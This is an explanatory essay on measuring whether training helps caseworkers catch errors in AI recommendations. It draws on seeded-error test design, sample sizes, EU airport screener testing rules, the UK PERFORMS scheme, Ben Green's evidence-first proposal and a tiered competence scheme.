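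where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the test should be able to tell apart. The factor 7.85 reflects the usual 5% significance level and a power of 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For a rise from 60% to 75%, the formula gives about 150 seeded errors per group. To detect a rise in wrongly overturned outputs from 5% to 12%, the office would need about 245 correct files per group.

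Even these numbers are too low if each reviewer sees several seeded errors, because results from the same person tend to be similar. Showing 12 errors to one caseworker provides less information than showing one error to each of 12 caseworkers. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1.

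With 20 caseworkers in each group and a ρ of 0.05, each caseworker would need 12 seeded errors, or 240 per group. With a ρ of 0.10, each would need 27, or 540 per group, which would take more than three months at two per caseworker a week. If ρ is above about 0.13, no number of seeded errors will be enough, and the office needs more caseworkers. Testing everyone before the course reduces the numbers somewhat, because the office can then allow for each person's starting skill.

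Few deployers have 40 reviewers, and a deployer with only two could never measure its course's effect on its own. Many deployers use the same system, though, and could pool their tests. The provider is well placed to organise this because it knows the system's faults and can reach all its customers. But it has a motive to choose test errors that are easy to spot, since good results make its product look safe. A sector association or a public authority would be more independent and could keep the test cases secret. A pooled result would show whether the course works for typical caseworkers, but an office with an unusually heavy workload would still have to check that it works there.

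### How airports test X-ray screeners

EU law already requires something close to this for people who screen baggage X-rays for weapons and explosives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2023, sets rules for "threat image projection". Without warning the screener, the software inserts a picture of a threat article into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows the image of a whole bag that contains one.

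The software shows a message whether the screener finds the planted threat or misses it. If they raise an alarm when the software has planted nothing, it shows another message so they know to treat the bag as a possible real threat. The system stores each screener's responses for at least 12 months. A national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

Screeners can use these images for their regular training if the library contains at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 threat articles and they spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Alternatively, they can complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. In both cases, their performance is evaluated every six months, and the results must be used to plan their next training.

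Every three years at most, screeners also need recertification. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), certification has since 1 January 2026 meant a formal confirmation of two things: that the person completed the relevant training, and that they have the competencies to do the job "to an acceptable level". Article 26(2) of the AI Act makes the same distinction between training and competence, but the aviation rules also specify how to establish each:

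- a theory test or a panel interview
- a practical test or, at recertification, an evaluation of performance at work
- a standardised image test of varying difficulty that covers every relevant category of prohibited article

The organisation that certifies screeners on the authority's behalf must be independent of their employers and, except for practical tests, of their instructors. Screeners who fail recertification lose the right to do the work, normally within three months. If an authority is no longer satisfied that an instructor's training produces the relevant competencies, it must withdraw approval of the course or have the instructor suspended. For dogs that screen cargo bound for the EU, a checklist includes whether their certification involves explosives hidden in a realistic simulated consignment.

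The regulation does not set an EU-wide pass mark for the image test, and each country standardises its own process. According to the European Civil Aviation Conference's *New guidance reinforces aviation security training* (2025), one of its task forces had just revised the guidance on certification criteria and planned to start work on scoring methods for X-ray tests in 2026. A further amendment in February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), dealt mainly with other subjects, such as access control and airport supplies.

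Evidence that this testing makes screeners better is harder to find than the rules requiring it. According to a profile published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the research organisation CASRA found that visual abilities and training largely determine screeners' performance. CASRA advises airports and authorities on selecting, training and assessing screeners, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Real bombs are also far too rare for anyone to measure whether screeners catch more of them with the programme than without it. The rules do show that regular individual testing during live work is feasible across a whole industry.

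Some of the method would not transfer easily to AI review. A caseworker needs many minutes to review a file, compared with the seconds a screener needs for an image, so a library of 6,000 cases would be impossible to use. Whether a recommendation is right can also depend on the country's benefits law, whereas a gun is prohibited at every airport.

### How breast-screening readers test themselves

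Specialists who read mammograms for the United Kingdom's breast-screening programme take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. They work through sets of about 60 difficult cases with known outcomes and decide whether each woman should return for further tests. Afterwards they can see which cancers they missed, which healthy women they would have recalled, and how they compare with other readers. The organisers look for readers whose results are well below those of their peers, rather than using a fixed pass mark. Those readers may need help or further training.

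The test cases are separate from live screening, so they cannot harm patients. But readers know they are taking a test, and a test set contains many cancers, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in an ordinary screening round. Scores are therefore better for comparing readers with each other than for estimating how many cancers they miss in the clinic.

It is also difficult to show that the scheme improves anyone's reading, because most readers take part and there is no obvious group of similar readers who never took the tests to compare them with. The scheme is most clearly useful for finding weak readers, which would also be valuable to a benefits office. Offices that use the same system could share one set of 60 benefits files, which would cost each office much less than writing its own.

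### Green's demand for evidence first

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that public agencies should test how well people and an algorithm work together before they introduce a system. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed the discretion of human decision-makers, and some called for meaningful human input. None required agencies to run such a test before using an algorithm.

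Green argues that human oversight should be presumed ineffective "unless proven otherwise", with the burden of proof on the agency. Developers would first run laboratory studies of how laypeople use the algorithm, which are quick and cheap and can reveal obvious problems. Developers and the agency would then test how practitioners use it. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these studies suggested that it would improve decisions and that people could do the oversight expected of them. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring these people afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

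The agency would have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green compares this to the rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

If the benefits office had followed this procedure, it would have compared caseworkers who had the system's recommendations with caseworkers who decided without them. This comparison is more basic than one between two courses, because if well-trained caseworkers make worse decisions with the system than without it, the office should reject the system rather than try to improve the course.

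Green does not expect training to fix the problems with human oversight. He thinks it can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. He also warns that successful oversight could legitimise systems that agencies should not use at all, such as police facial recognition. A good test result would not settle whether an agency should use a system.

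His proposal might lead an agency to delay or abandon an algorithm that would have helped people, and a laboratory study can't reproduce how six months of mostly sound recommendations affects caseworkers. His survey is also several years old, and United States agencies now have to assess the people who operate high-impact AI, although they can choose how. His main argument still holds up well. An agency can test whether its oversight works because it controls the system, the files and the staff, while a claimant who is wrongly refused can't.

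### Interface's three tiers and the debate over certificates

Interface proposes a lighter scheme that would cover every organisation under the AI Act's literacy duty. It would place staff in one of three tiers according to what they do with AI, regardless of seniority. A director who never uses the benefits system could be in the lowest tier and a newly hired caseworker in the highest.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should know or be able to do | Evidence |
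|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All staff and contractors | Know which AI systems the organisation uses, their general risks and where to report problems | Record of awareness training or a similar measure |
| L1 | People who have to use AI in their role | Know how their systems fail and how to check outputs | Records of system-specific training, with written reasons for it |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | Recognise malfunctions and bias, and know when and how to intervene | Documented competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

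The tiers are cumulative, so the caseworkers in L2 would also need everything in L0 and L1. The scheme's main strength is that it requires the most evidence where a mistake can do the most harm, so a shop whose staff occasionally use a chatbot would need only a simple record.

The competence assessment is the weak point because Interface does not specify what it should consist of. The benefits office could give its ten-question quiz once a year, file the scores and claim to be in L2. Requiring organisations to test reviewers on realistic cases, and to record both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they overturn, would close that gap.

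Interface advises against introducing an AI literacy certificate yet. In the downloadable version of its brief, it argues that a certificate without a validated way to measure learning would formalise box-ticking and lend "the look of rigour to untested courses". It wants governments to commission such a measure with industry, training providers and researchers rather than leave the task to the market.

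People who complete short courses on the United Kingdom's AI Skills Hub earn a government-backed digital badge meant to signal their competence to any employer. The courses must meet a national benchmark, which gives some assurance about their content, but this is weaker than assurance that a particular badge holder can catch errors.

Employees could take a certificate to a new job, and a small employer that can't test its own staff could rely on a test held elsewhere. Interface also wants workers to be able to carry recognised skills between employers, so the disagreement is mostly about timing. Judging by airport screening, a useful certificate would need a practical test, an independent examiner and an expiry date. A certificate for people who review AI output would also have to name the system it covers, because a caseworker who knows the faults of one product may miss those of another.

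### Cost, monitoring and other objections

Testing can take more staff time than the training it evaluates. Suppose each caseworker reviews 12 seeded files with errors and 12 without, at 15 minutes per file. Each person would spend six hours on the test, and the whole office would spend 240, three times the 80 hours its 40 caseworkers spent on the two-hour course. The office also has to prepare the cases, and real claimants wait longer. The effort is still easier to justify for the benefits office than for a firm with two recruiters and a few dozen applications a month. Such a firm could use a shared test set, or have someone recheck a random sample of the outputs its recruiters accepted.

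Employees may fairly object that a seeded-error test is a form of surveillance. Results linked to a name are personal data, and in some countries an employer must involve employee representatives before it monitors performance this way. The office needs only group results to find out whether a course works, so it can remove the names once it has matched each person's scores. It needs a named result if it wants to establish whether a particular caseworker is competent. It should tell staff in advance which purpose the test serves. Under the aviation rules, screeners receive their own results and the findings are used for further training, but authorities may also consider those results at recertification. Caseworkers would have less reason to resent the test if a poor score led first to practice or a lighter caseload. A score based on 20 cases is too uncertain to justify dismissing someone.

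A more serious danger is that a seeded error reaches a real person. If the office planted a wrong refusal in a genuine application and the caseworker accepted it, a household could lose its income because of a test. Fictitious applicants avoid most of this risk, provided the software blocks any payment, letter or entry in another database. They must look real, or caseworkers will recognise them. If invented files are not realistic enough, the office can use closed cases with identifying details changed. It should not alter a live recommendation unless someone is certain to intercept the decision before it takes effect.

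Staff may also learn to pass the test without getting better at their work. If every seeded error involves irregular earnings, caseworkers will check earnings and neglect household size. The airport rules address this with large image libraries, and a screener must not see the same composite bag twice within 12 months. An office with a few dozen test cases can retire each one after use, add errors from recent appeals and include types of error that the course didn't mention.

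The best safeguard is to compare the results with the share of real errors that caseworkers catch, which the office can estimate by having a supervisor recheck a random sample of accepted files. If caseworkers catch 80% of seeded errors but only 40% of real ones, the seeded cases are too easy or too recognisable, and the office should not use the 80% figure as evidence that its training works.
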